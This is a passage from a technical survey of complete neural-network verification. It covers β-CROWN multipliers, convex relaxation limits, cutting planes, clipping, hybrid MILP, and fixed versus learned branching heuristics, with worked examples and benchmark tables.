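When the verifier splits on neuron a and turns it off, the inputs must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. CROWN can replace a with 0, but its backward pass still maximises over the whole input region, including inputs for which a is on. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem by adding a multiplier, β, for each split.

Suppose that a is off and the verifier has to maximise x₁ + 0.5x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Ignoring the split gives 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this branch, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) can only raise the objective or leave it unchanged, provided that β is not negative. The maximum of the new expression is therefore still an upper bound:

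x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ (1 − β)x₁ + (0.5 − β)x₂ ≤ |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|.

| β | Expression to maximise | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x₁ | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| 2 | −x₁ − 1.5x₂ | 2.5 |

The true maximum is 0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Every row gives a valid bound, although β = 2 gives a worse one than ignoring the split.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect branches that contain no inputs. Suppose one split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and another requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. If both have the multiplier β, the two added terms are β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and β(−1 − x₁ − x₂), which add up to −2β. Raising β lowers the bound without limit, so the verifier can close the branch. CROWN alone cannot detect such contradictions, so Xu and colleagues had to check for them with a linear programming solver. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with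 β is complete without that solver.

### Why tuning cannot make a proof wrong

Gradient descent can stop too early, overshoot or settle on a poor solution, but in a verifier these failures affect only the tightness of a bound. After each step, the verifier moves any α outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it and resets any negative β to zero. All values of α and β within these limits give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any point and use the best one so far.

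This argument covers the mathematics, but not bugs in the code or rounding errors. It also extends beyond ReLUs. Akinwande and colleagues apply it to a neural network that steers a physical system with nonlinear equations of motion. They enclose the equations between flat surfaces of adjustable slope and, for any slope, shift each surface until it lies entirely on the correct side of the curve. The verifier can then bound the network and the system's motion together over many time steps.

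### What the speed is worth

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on a standard set of 100 properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property. An older verifier that used linear programming took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN, using the same rule for choosing splits, took 226 seconds on average and timed out on 6%. The older verifier averaged about 1,000 branches per property and β-CROWN about 510,000, so β-CROWN processed branches roughly 5,000 times as fast. The exact ratio is unreliable because the older verifier's figures come from its developers' own experiments, but β-CROWN clearly gained by bounding far more branches rather than by needing fewer.

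De Palma and colleagues reached similar speeds by designing a method that solves the linear programs themselves on a GPU, several hundred at a time, and combining it with a new rule for choosing splits. Their verifier cut average verification times by factors of up to 50.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Tuning cannot improve the bound of 3 on the running example. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1 and output 1, so y is 2. The upper lines allow each neuron to output 1.5, which gives 3. Each line is the best possible for its neuron, given only the range of its sum. The bound is loose because it treats the two neurons separately.

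Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that a large family of methods has this limit, including CROWN and the others that replace each activation function with a convex region (one without dents or holes) around its graph. Methods that use multipliers have the same limit as those that work on the relaxed problem directly.

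They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that any method in the family could achieve. These guaranteed only slightly larger radii than an existing method that takes little computation. Attacks found misclassified images only at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as the guaranteed ones. The true radius lies between the two, so part of that gap may be due to weak attacks. But when Salman and colleagues estimated how many images could be misclassified, a significant gap remained even where they had exact answers from MILP.

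The barrier applies to a single bound on the whole region, and splitting the region avoids it. On one digit classifier, Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with two methods that use tighter relaxations. PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons jointly, proved 44.5% of images robust in an average of 136 seconds. SDP-FO, which uses semidefinite programming, proved 43.4% and needed more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% in 21 seconds. Attacks succeeded on 23.5% of the images, so no method could have proved more than 76.5% robust. At least on this network, computing many loose bounds proved more images robust than computing one tight bound, and took less time.

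### Tighter relaxations and cutting planes

A verifier can also tighten the relaxation itself. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this while still treating one neuron at a time, by considering the neuron's separate inputs as well as their sum. In the running example, x₁ is at most 1, so a ≤ 1 + x₂ and b ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, which is exact and requires no splits. In general, a neuron can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a verifier has to select the useful ones as it runs.

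A verifier can also add constraints that involve several neurons. In the example, a + b ≤ 2 holds for every input but rules out the point where both neurons output 1.5. Researchers in optimisation call such a constraint a cutting plane, or cut. GCP-CROWN, an extension of β-CROWN, takes cuts from a MILP solver and gives each one a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits. The GPU can then include the cuts in the backward pass.

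BICCOS, a later extension, gets its cuts from branches the verifier has already closed. Let z₁ be 1 if neuron 1 is on and 0 if it is off, and define z₅ likewise for neuron 5. If the branch with neuron 1 on and neuron 5 off contains no counterexample, any remaining counterexample must satisfy z₁ + (1 − z₅) ≤ 1. This is a conflict clause written as an inequality, so α,β-CROWN has in effect acquired the conflict learning it lacked when NeuralSAT's developers first compared the two. The α,β-CROWN team lists both extensions among the tool's components in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

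Computing joint constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore compute them for only two or three neurons at a time, chosen with a score adapted from a rule for choosing splits. For each candidate constraint, their method computes a bound for every combination of the neurons being on or off and keeps the loosest one. On the running example, the four combinations give limits of 0, 2, 2 and 2 for a + b, so the method would add a + b ≤ 2. They stop at three neurons because the number of candidates rises from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

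Shmuel and Katz added this to Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness properties of small digit classifiers. Marabou solved 301 with the new constraints and 202 without them. One network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional properties. A version that computed joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because computing them took so long. The method also slowed Marabou on many properties that it could solve quickly without tighter bounds. The comparison did not include α,β-CROWN.

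### Clip-and-Verify

Verifiers rarely recompute the ranges of all hidden neurons after every split, although β-CROWN can in principle do so. In one example from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), recomputing them takes ten seconds per subproblem, and there may be millions of subproblems. Verifiers therefore compute the ranges once at the start, and these become looser than necessary as the splits accumulate.

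Clip-and-Verify tightens them cheaply with linear constraints that the verifier has already computed. One source is the bound on the output. In the running example, the backward pass gave y ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves that y is below 2.5 wherever x₁ is below 0.5. Only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 still need checking. On that smaller region, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and new upper lines give

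y ≤ 0.8 × (2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without any splits, although neither the original linear bound nor any tuning of it could.

Splits also provide constraints. If a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, neither input can be above 0, and the region shrinks to a quarter of its area. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. The verifier can then recompute the ranges of all hidden neurons from stored linear bounds, which takes 0.3 seconds in the example above.

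Their more compute-intensive version, complete clipping, applies the constraints to individual neurons. With a single constraint, this is the earlier β problem. The bound |1 − β| + |0.5 − β| is made of straight pieces that meet at β = 0.5 and β = 1, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. The verifier can find that corner without gradient descent by sorting the corners and finding where the slope stops being negative. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues found this more than 880 times as fast as Gurobi at similar accuracy, even when they stopped Gurobi after ten iterations.

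Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems on LSNC, the benchmark about drone controllers, by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took longer. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. It helped most on the hardest tasks. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN finished in 29 hours with complete clipping, but did not finish within three days with relaxed clipping or without clipping.

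Zhou and colleagues also measured how much each extension helps on image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of images that each version proved robust. The last column gives the percentage of images on which attacks failed, which is the most that any sound verifier could prove robust.

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Attacks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
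| Digits (CNN-A-Adv) | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Photographs (CNN-B-Adv) | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| Photographs (oval22) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Photographs (cifar100-2024) | 59.5 | not tested | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |

The digit classifier is almost completely settled. On CNN-B-Adv, however, three extensions together added only 4.5 percentage points and left 13.5 undecided.

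### Hybrid MILP

More time does not necessarily help with the instances that remain. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, ran α,β-CROWN on a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs. It proved 33% of images robust with a limit of 10 seconds per image and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds, although attacks failed on 90%. A longer limit lets the verifier process proportionally more branches, but the number it needs can grow exponentially. In the same tests, α,β-CROWN decided every image, in about two seconds each, on a network with 107,496 ReLUs that had gone through certified training. This was apparently the network that Tjeng and colleagues verified.

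Liao and colleagues' verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 seconds on the two larger networks they tested. For each image still undecided, it then works through the network one layer at a time. It solves a small MILP for each neuron to find a tighter range, which it uses when it reaches the next layer. Each MILP is partial, meaning it gives only a few ReLUs an exact 0-or-1 variable and relaxes the rest. With K exact ReLUs, there are at most 2^K on/off patterns to consider, however large the network is.

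The method depends on choosing the right ReLUs to treat exactly. Hybrid MILP first solves the problem with every ReLU relaxed, then scores each neuron by how much the relaxation's error at the solution raises the bound. In the running example, one solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the relaxation sets a and b to 1.5 instead of their true value of 1, and each neuron's score is 0.5.

The score is an upper limit on how much treating that one neuron exactly can help. Making only a exact leaves the bound on y at 3, because the solver can move to x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the true value of a is 2 and the relaxation still allows b to be 1. Making both exact lowers the bound to 2. Still, Liao and colleagues found that 4 ReLUs chosen by their score gave about the same accuracy as 24 chosen by an earlier rule.

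For each neuron in the second layer of the digit classifiers, Hybrid MILP uses an exact encoding for 48 ReLUs. The number falls to 21 in the third layer and keeps falling in deeper layers, because the problems grow with depth, but it rises to 14 for the output layer. Neurons within a layer do not depend on one another, so the verifier can process them in parallel.

The table below shows the percentage of images that each method left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets. Refined β-CROWN is an earlier method that also uses MILP to tighten ranges before splitting, but treats all ReLUs exactly. "5 × 100" means five layers of 100 neurons.

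| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| Digits, 8 × 100 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| Digits, 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | did not scale | 10% (402 s) |
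| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | did not scale | 11% (417 s) |

Liao and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of up to 40% in undecided instances, leaving 8% to 15% undecided, at 46 to 417 seconds per image. The 40% refers to percentage points, but the largest drop in the table is 46 points. The largest network, CNN-B-Adv, has about 2 million parameters.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN overstates the benefit of the new idea. On the four smallest networks, Refined β-CROWN had already achieved most of the improvement in similar times, which suggests that the main benefit comes from using MILP to tighten the hidden ranges. Hybrid MILP's own contribution is to make this tightening fast enough to use on larger networks, and the evidence for that comes from two networks with 100 images each.

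Hybrid MILP's lead on CNN-B-Adv may also have shrunk. Liao and colleagues did not run GCP-CROWN because they had no access to the MILP solver it requires. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on the same network, BICCOS with clipping left 13.5% of images undecided, compared with 11% for Hybrid MILP, and took an average of only 8 seconds on the images it proved. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different images and Zhou and colleagues' average time excludes failures. The two approaches may well work better together, since Hybrid MILP could use a newer α,β-CROWN for its first stage.

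### Is this machine learning?

α,β-CROWN uses PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and a large run may adjust many thousands of numbers by gradient descent. But it tunes them only for the problem at hand, and what it finds for one network teaches it nothing about the next.

α and β are not learned components, because no training data goes into them. They are optimised afresh for each problem, so they avoid a weakness of trained models, which can perform badly on networks unlike those they were trained on. Machine learning has contributed to the progress described here mostly through its hardware, software and optimisation methods, and very little through learning from examples.

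De Palma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They tune their bounds by gradient methods on a GPU, but contrast their work with strategies "based on learning algorithms", which train a neural network in advance to choose which neuron to split. They report that their own rule, an estimate that takes little compute followed by a quick calculation of bounds, performs about as well without the "large offline training cost".

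## Choosing what to split: fixed rules and trained models

A verifier's running time depends on how fast it can bound each case and how many cases there are. The number of cases depends on which neurons it splits. It chooses them with a branching heuristic, which can be a fixed rule or a trained model.

### Why the order matters

Suppose the running example has ten more neurons, d₁ to d₁₀. Each applies a ReLU to its own new input, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output becomes y = a + b + 0.01 × (d₁ + … + d₁₀). Together the new neurons add at most 0.1, so y never exceeds 2.1 and the property "y is below 2.5" is still true. The linear bound on y rises from 3 to 3.1.

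A verifier that splits on a, and then on b where it has to, still needs only three leaves, and y is at most 2.1 in each. It never has to split the new neurons. But suppose it splits on all ten of them first. None of those splits reveals anything about a or b, so no branch closes. The verifier ends up with 1,024 copies of the original problem, each of which needs the same three leaves. The tree now has 3,072 leaves. (A solver that learns from conflicts could avoid much of the repetition.)

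Both trees prove the same property because every split covers both cases of a neuron. A bad splitting order can therefore cause a timeout but not a false proof.

### Fixed rules

The most thorough rule is strong branching, which comes from integer programming. The verifier tries every possible split, bounds both of the resulting cases, and keeps the split that improves the bounds most. In the example, the bound has to fall from 3.1 to below 2.5:

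| Neuron split | Bound on y if off | Bound on y if on |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| b | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| any of d₁ to d₁₀ | 3.09 | 3.1 |

Splitting on a or b closes one case immediately, so either is a much better choice than the others. On a real network, though, trying every option takes far too long. The network in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) typically had about 1,300 unstable neurons. Trying 140 of them took roughly 200 seconds, so trying them all would take about half an hour per split.

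BaBSR, a rule by Rudy Bunel and colleagues, replaces these trials with an estimate that scores every neuron in a single backward pass. If we ignore the constants that neurons add to their sums, a neuron's score is its weight in that pass multiplied by the gap between the ReLU and the upper line at zero, where the gap is widest. The score is 1 × 1 = 1 for both a and b, and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for each of the new neurons. The estimate is quick to compute because it ignores how a split would change the backward pass through the earlier layers.

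Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines an estimate with a few trials. It uses scores like BaBSR's to shortlist up to two neurons per layer. Then it bounds both cases for each shortlisted neuron, using CROWN and a similar method, and picks the neuron whose worse case has the best bound. In the example, the trials alone would not identify a good choice, because the worse case stays at 3.1 for every neuron. The shortlist prevents a bad choice by excluding the new neurons, whose scores are too low. α,β-CROWN normally uses FSB.

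Marabou's own rule, pseudo-impact, splits the neuron that seems to affect DeepSoI's total mismatch most, based on how earlier splits on that neuron changed the total. The rule learns in a loose sense, but only within one run. Marabou also offers BaBSR and polarity, a rule that prioritizes neurons whose range is balanced around zero.

### A model that imitates strong branching

Lu and Kumar's idea was to run strong branching in advance on many examples and train a model to predict its choices. They used a graph neural network, a kind of model that takes a graph as its input and passes information along the edges. Here the graph is the network being verified, with its neurons and inputs as the nodes and its weights on the edges. To choose a split, the verifier does the following:

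1. It describes each neuron with a few numbers, including its current upper and lower limits, the constant it adds, and values from the linear program that bounded the current case.
2. It gives each neuron a list of 64 more numbers, all zero at first. It updates these lists layer by layer from the inputs to the output and back again, combining each neuron's description with the lists of its neighbours. It does this twice.
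3. A small scoring network turns each unstable neuron's list into a score, and the verifier splits on the neuron with the highest score.

The update functions are the same for networks of any size, so the model can run on networks it was not trained on.

The model's target is the share of the shortfall that a split removes, averaged over its two cases. In the example, the bound of 3.1 is 0.6 too high. Splitting on a removes the whole shortfall in one case and none in the other, so it scores 0.5. Splitting on d₁ scores about 0.008. Lu and Kumar sorted the neurons into ten classes by this score and trained the model only to rank higher classes above lower ones, because many neurons are about equally good to split on and learning their exact order would be wasted effort.

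Lu and Kumar trained the model on data from 565 properties of a single network, an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. On properties held out from training, 83% of the model's choices were correct by their criterion.

Even occasional bad splits can add a lot of computation, because the two cases each one creates look much like the original and the model is likely to make the same mistake in both. Lu and Kumar therefore added a fallback. If the model's split removes less than 20% of the shortfall, the verifier also tries BaBSR's choice and keeps the better split. On average the model still made 93% to 96% of the choices, although for one property the fallback made 65% of them.

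They also tested a version with online learning, which keeps adjusting the model during a proof. When BaBSR's choice beats the model's, and the model has made the same mistake at least twice, the verifier takes one training step towards BaBSR's choice. The adjustments apply only to the property being verified.

The table shows the mean time per property. The wide and deep networks test whether the model works on larger networks without retraining.

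| Network and properties | Neurons | BaBSR | Trained model | With online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 3,172 | 545 s | 273 s | 209 s |
| Base, medium | 3,172 | 1,370 s | 592 s | 556 s |
| Base, hard | 3,172 | 3,128 s | 1,577 s | 1,369 s |
| Wide | 6,244 | 4,137 s | 2,368 s | 2,179 s |
| Deep | 6,756 | 4,016 s | 2,309 s | 2,220 s |

On the hard properties, the model also cut the share of timeouts from 41.3% to 21.6%. This comparison is a little unfair to BaBSR, because "hard" properties are those on which BaBSR needed more than 2,400 seconds, and almost any different method would look better on them than on a neutral selection. A MILP solver was slower than BaBSR on the easy and medium properties but faster on the hard ones. But the trained model also halved the time on the easy properties, where the selection favours BaBSR, so most of the gain is probably real.

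The transfer to larger networks is encouraging but narrow. Mean time fell by about 43% on both the wide and the deep network, and the model timed out on 12.7% of the wide network's properties and 4.8% of the deep network's. BaBSR had no timeouts on either, but only because Lu and Kumar had used it to select the properties. Both networks are about twice the size of the base network, classify the same kind of photographs and went through the same kind of robust training. When Lu and Kumar tried the model on a classifier of handwritten digits, BaBSR beat it on all 20 properties. A new model trained on digits reduced the mean time by only 29%, even on the network it was trained on.

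### Reinforcement learning in Marabou

In *Learning to Split*, Maya Swisa and Guy Katz trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards or penalties that follow its choices. They intended it for users who check many related properties of the same network, so that experience from one proof could help with the next.

At each step, the agent receives the limits of each neuron that the verifier could split, along with that neuron's scores under several fixed rules. It also receives the number of neurons still unsettled, the depth in the search tree and the number of splits so far. The agent then picks a neuron and one of its two cases.

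The reward is a penalty given once the verifier has finished everything below that split. It equals the number of splits the verifier made there divided by the number in a complete tree. With three unsettled neurons, a complete tree has seven splits, so if the verifier made two, the penalty is 2/7.

The agent probably learns little from this penalty about the choices near the top of the tree, which matter most. With 50 unsettled neurons, a complete tree has about 10¹⁵ splits, so a choice that leads to ten further splits and one that leads to ten thousand both receive a penalty of practically zero.

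Training from scratch brought no gain, so Swisa and Katz first trained the agent on recorded runs of the fixed rules for 5,000 steps and then let it learn from its own choices for another 40,000. Training took about two hours per agent. They trained one agent for four safety properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and another for robustness properties of a single ACAS Xu network. Each agent was trained on about 5% of the queries and tested on the rest, with a limit of one hour per query. Every run used pseudo-impact for the first three splits.

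| Rule | Safety: mean time | Safety: timeouts (of 170) | Robustness: mean time | Robustness: timeouts (of 2,970) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 693 s | 23 | 328 s | 122 |
| Polarity | 771 s | 27 | 349 s | 144 |
| BaBSR | 776 s | 25 | 377 s | 176 |
| Pseudo-impact | 1,347 s | 63 | 750 s | 563 |

Swisa and Katz report that the agent reduced average time by between 5.88% and 56.20%. Both figures come from the robustness test, where the agent saved 5.88% against polarity and 56.20% against pseudo-impact. Switching from pseudo-impact to polarity would achieve most of the larger saving, cutting the mean time by 53% without any training. The agent saved 10% on safety and 6% on robustness compared with the best fixed rule in each test.

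Every network in these tests had 300 neurons, so the tests don't measure scaling to larger ones. They show an improvement to Marabou, but not to the state of the art, since the best tools in the 2026 competition solved all of their ACAS Xu instances in under two minutes each.

### Fixed rules that do as well

De Palma and colleagues, including Kumar, compared FSB with Lu and Kumar's model. They retrained the model for their own faster bounding method and ran every rule with that method, on 100 properties for each of the three CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the mean time, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

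| Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s (20%) | 524 s (11%) | 234 s (4%) |
| Trained model | 634 s (14%) | 275 s (6%) | 88 s (1%) |
| FSB | 546 s (12%) | 247 s (6%) | 32 s (0%) |

FSB was faster on all three networks and needed fewer cases on each, so its choices were better, not just quicker. The comparison left out online learning, which, judging by Lu and Kumar's figures, might have closed the gap on the base and wide networks but not on the deep one.

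A likely reason for FSB's success is that bounds had become much faster to compute. In Lu and Kumar's verifier, each linear program took between 1 and 10 seconds, while the model chose a split in less than a tenth of a second, so predicting the result of a trial was much faster than running one. A verifier that computes bounds quickly on a graphics processor can run a few trials instead of predicting their results.

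Fixed rules have continued to improve since. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) use the fact that a failed bound points to an input where the relaxed network seems to break the property. They score each neuron by the gap between its upper line and the true ReLU at that input, multiplied by the neuron's weight in the backward pass. They ignore errors in the lower line because gradient descent can already reduce those.

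In their example, two neurons have equal weights. The first neuron's sum ranges from −2 to 18 and the second's from −4 to 4. If the sums at the suspicious input are 8 and 0, the upper lines overestimate the neurons' outputs by 1 and 2, so splitting the second neuron removes twice as much error. A rule that selects the neuron with the wider range would split the first instead.

Li and colleagues tested this rule in α,β-CROWN, apparently on the same three networks. The results below are again mean times.

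| Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 41 s | 25 s | 9.8 s |
| FSB | 26 s | 20 s | 10.3 s |
| Li and colleagues' rule | 29 s | 31 s | 7.1 s |

No rule is best in every case, and the differences in running time are now small. On the deep network, BaBSR needed an average of 1,699 branches and the new rule only 8, but the new rule was less than three seconds faster. A very bad rule still makes verification much slower. When Li and colleagues replaced the weights from the backward pass with the network's true gradients, the average on the deep network rose to about 311,000 branches and 212 seconds.

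### Looking two splits ahead

FSB judges a split by its immediate effect. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, tested whether looking further ahead helps. For each neuron on a shortlist, their method simulates the split, then simulates a second split in each of the two resulting cases, and scores the outcome. It does this only for the first few levels of the tree, where a bad choice does the most damage, and then switches to an ordinary rule.

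In the running example, a difference between choices appears only after the second split. Splitting on a and then on b lowers the upper bound on y to 2.1 or less in every case, whereas splitting on d₁ and then on a still leaves cases with bounds of 3.09 and 3.1.

Marabou bases the score on how many neurons each case settles as always on or always off. If one case settles m neurons and the other n, the score is mn/(m + n + 1). This formula favours balanced splits. For example, settling five neurons in each case scores 2.3, while settling nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8. α,β-CROWN bases the score on how much the neurons' ranges narrow.

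The simulations also produce facts that the verifier can keep. If a neuron is off in both cases of a simulated split, it is off everywhere, and the verifier never has to split it. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they consider it unsound because CROWN's bounds can get looser after a split. That seems too cautious, since a looser bound is still valid and the verifier could keep whichever bound is tighter.

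Over all six sets of instances that Davis and colleagues tried in Marabou, lookahead raised the number solved from 1,192 to 1,228 with BaBSR as the ordinary rule and from 1,174 to 1,201 with pseudo-impact, an increase of 2% to 3%. The headline figure of up to 57% more instances solved comes from one benchmark with BaBSR, where the number rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 instances and FSB solved 617, but lookahead was faster by an average of 15% to 24% on the properties it proved by branching.

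Even the 57% gain may be partly luck. Marabou solved 47 instances of that benchmark with lookahead on the top five levels, but only 36 with four, six or eight levels, and 45 with ten. There is no obvious reason why five levels should be so much better than four or six.

Lookahead saves time only on difficult instances. It cut Marabou's time on one hard instance from 538 to 66 seconds, of which the simulations took 7, but raised it on an easy instance from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

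Davis and colleagues did not compare lookahead with trained models. They object that such models need training in advance and are "typically tied to the distribution of training data". The failed transfer from photographs to digits supports the second objection, as does Swisa and Katz's decision to train a separate agent for each of their two tests. However, the successful transfer to the wide and deep networks shows that a trained model can work on some networks outside that distribution.

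They also suggest combining the two approaches by letting a trained model draw up the shortlist for lookahead. This would make the model's mistakes less harmful, because a poor candidate would do badly in the simulation and the verifier would choose a better one. In Lu and Kumar's design, the verifier looks for an alternative only when the model's choice is clearly bad. The model could still leave all the good neurons off the list. It would also have to produce better shortlists than BaBSR does in a single backward pass, and Davis and colleagues did not test whether a model can.

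### How many queries repay the training

A trained model is worthwhile only if it saves more time than its training takes. The published times allow a rough calculation.

Lu and Kumar's main cost was running strong branching to produce examples. They generated 23,881 of them at roughly 200 seconds each, which comes to about 1,330 hours on one processor core. Training the model then took at most 7 hours. The total is about 4.8 million seconds, not counting the time they spent choosing suitable properties. Swisa and Katz's agents took about 7,200 seconds each. Dividing these costs by the average time saved per query gives the number of queries needed to break even:

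| Trained model and queries | Compared with | Saved per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Kumar, base, easy | BaBSR | 273 s | 17,600 |
| Lu and Kumar, base, hard | BaBSR | 1,551 s | 3,100 |
| Lu and Kumar, wide | BaBSR | 1,770 s | 2,700 |
| Lu and Kumar, deep | BaBSR | 1,708 s | 2,800 |
| Swisa and Katz, safety | Polarity | 79 s | 92 |
| Swisa and Katz, safety | Pseudo-impact | 654 s | 11 |
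| Swisa and Katz, robustness | Polarity | 21 s | 351 |
| Swisa and Katz, robustness | Pseudo-impact | 422 s | 17 |

Lu and Kumar's model saved about 650 hours over the 2,216 CIFAR-10 properties in its main tests, half the time its training took. Someone checking every image in a large test set could easily save more time than the training takes, but someone with a few dozen properties would not. Swisa and Katz's agents made up their training time within their own tests, even compared with polarity, because their training is so short that small savings per query are enough.

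Whether training a model is worthwhile depends more on the rule it is compared with than on how much computation the training takes. FSB beat Lu and Kumar's model on average on all three networks, so no number of queries would make up for the training if the alternative is FSB.

Faster verifiers also leave less time for a trained model to save. α,β-CROWN with FSB now takes an average of 26 seconds on the base network, so even a rule that reduced this to zero would need more than 180,000 queries to recover the 4.8 million seconds spent on training. Training would take less time today because the same fast bounds could generate the examples, so fewer queries would be needed. But a trained model now has to beat a strong fixed rule by a wide margin on queries that are still slow, and nobody has yet entered one in the verification competition.

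### Which case to explore next

A verifier also has to choose which open case to work on next. A good order can lead to a counterexample much sooner if the property is false, but order makes little difference if the property is true, because the verifier then has to close every case.

ABONN, the verifier in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), prioritizes cases that seem more likely to contain a counterexample. It chooses among them with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against little-explored ones. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) also concerns the order in which cases are examined, and uses an existing rule to choose which neuron to split.

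The verifier can also save time by not bounding every case on the way down. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that in α,β-CROWN, the bound after a split was at least as good as the one before it in 96.6% to 99.9% of steps, depending on the network. Their method therefore splits several neurons at once and checks whether the resulting case closes. If it doesn't, the method jumps further ahead. If it does, the method searches back for the earliest point on the path at which the case would have closed, to avoid unnecessary splits. Another version predicts where that point lies from the rate of improvement so far.

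The verifier must still resolve every case that branches off along the way, so the proof covers every input. The method reduced average time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems from five networks. It takes its order of neurons from an extended version of FSB, so it supplements a good splitting rule rather than replacing it.

### Choosing the verifier and its settings

Prediction can also help in choosing which verifier to run, but only if different verifiers are good at different instances. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. Of 2,500 instances with ReLU networks for handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five verifiers that ran on CPUs, but only 42 were solved by all five. For the three GPU verifiers, the corresponding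 numbers were 2,308 and 948.

These figures exaggerate the benefit of choosing well, because one weak verifier is enough to make the second number small. But König also measured how much each verifier adds to the others and found that the best ones complement each other strongly. The same was true in the 2022 competition, where the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN scored competitively on fully connected networks, yet each solved many instances that the other did not.

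Researchers have already trained models to select verifiers for ordinary software. *MFH* (2025) describes one that chooses among 20 verifiers, with a prediction accuracy of 91.47% on more than 15,000 tasks. Accuracy fell by only 0.84% when the researchers added ten new verifiers. Selecting verifiers for neural networks may be easier or harder, and a selector would also have to outperform the simpler approach of running two complementary verifiers side by side.

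A selector's verdicts are only as reliable as those of the verifiers it can choose from. König notes that even leading verifiers sometimes disagree about the same instance. Adding a verifier to the pool may help the selector solve more instances, but it also brings in that verifier's bugs.

A verifier's settings also affect its speed. According to König, most verifiers have dozens of settings or rely on solvers that have many of their own. Developers adjust these to each benchmark before a competition, while ordinary users tend to keep the defaults, as König did in the tests. Automatic configuration replaces the manual work with a program that tries many combinations of settings on sample instances and keeps the fastest. As with a trained branching rule, this saves time overall only if later queries are shortened by more than the time spent searching.

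Most settings affect only speed, but some, such as the numerical tolerances of a MILP solver, can affect whether a verdict is correct. A search that optimizes only for speed could loosen these tolerances unless someone fixes their values beforehand.

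## Verifying a smaller model in place of the network

The methods described so far analyse the network itself. Another approach is to analyse a simpler model, called a surrogate, in its place. A proof about the surrogate applies to the network only if there is a guaranteed limit on how far the two can differ. Merging neurons by suitable rules produces a small network whose output is never below the original's. A trained or fitted surrogate needs a separate proof that its error stays within a limit. If the two models have only been shown to agree on a sample of inputs, the result is only a statistical estimate.

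### Merging neurons

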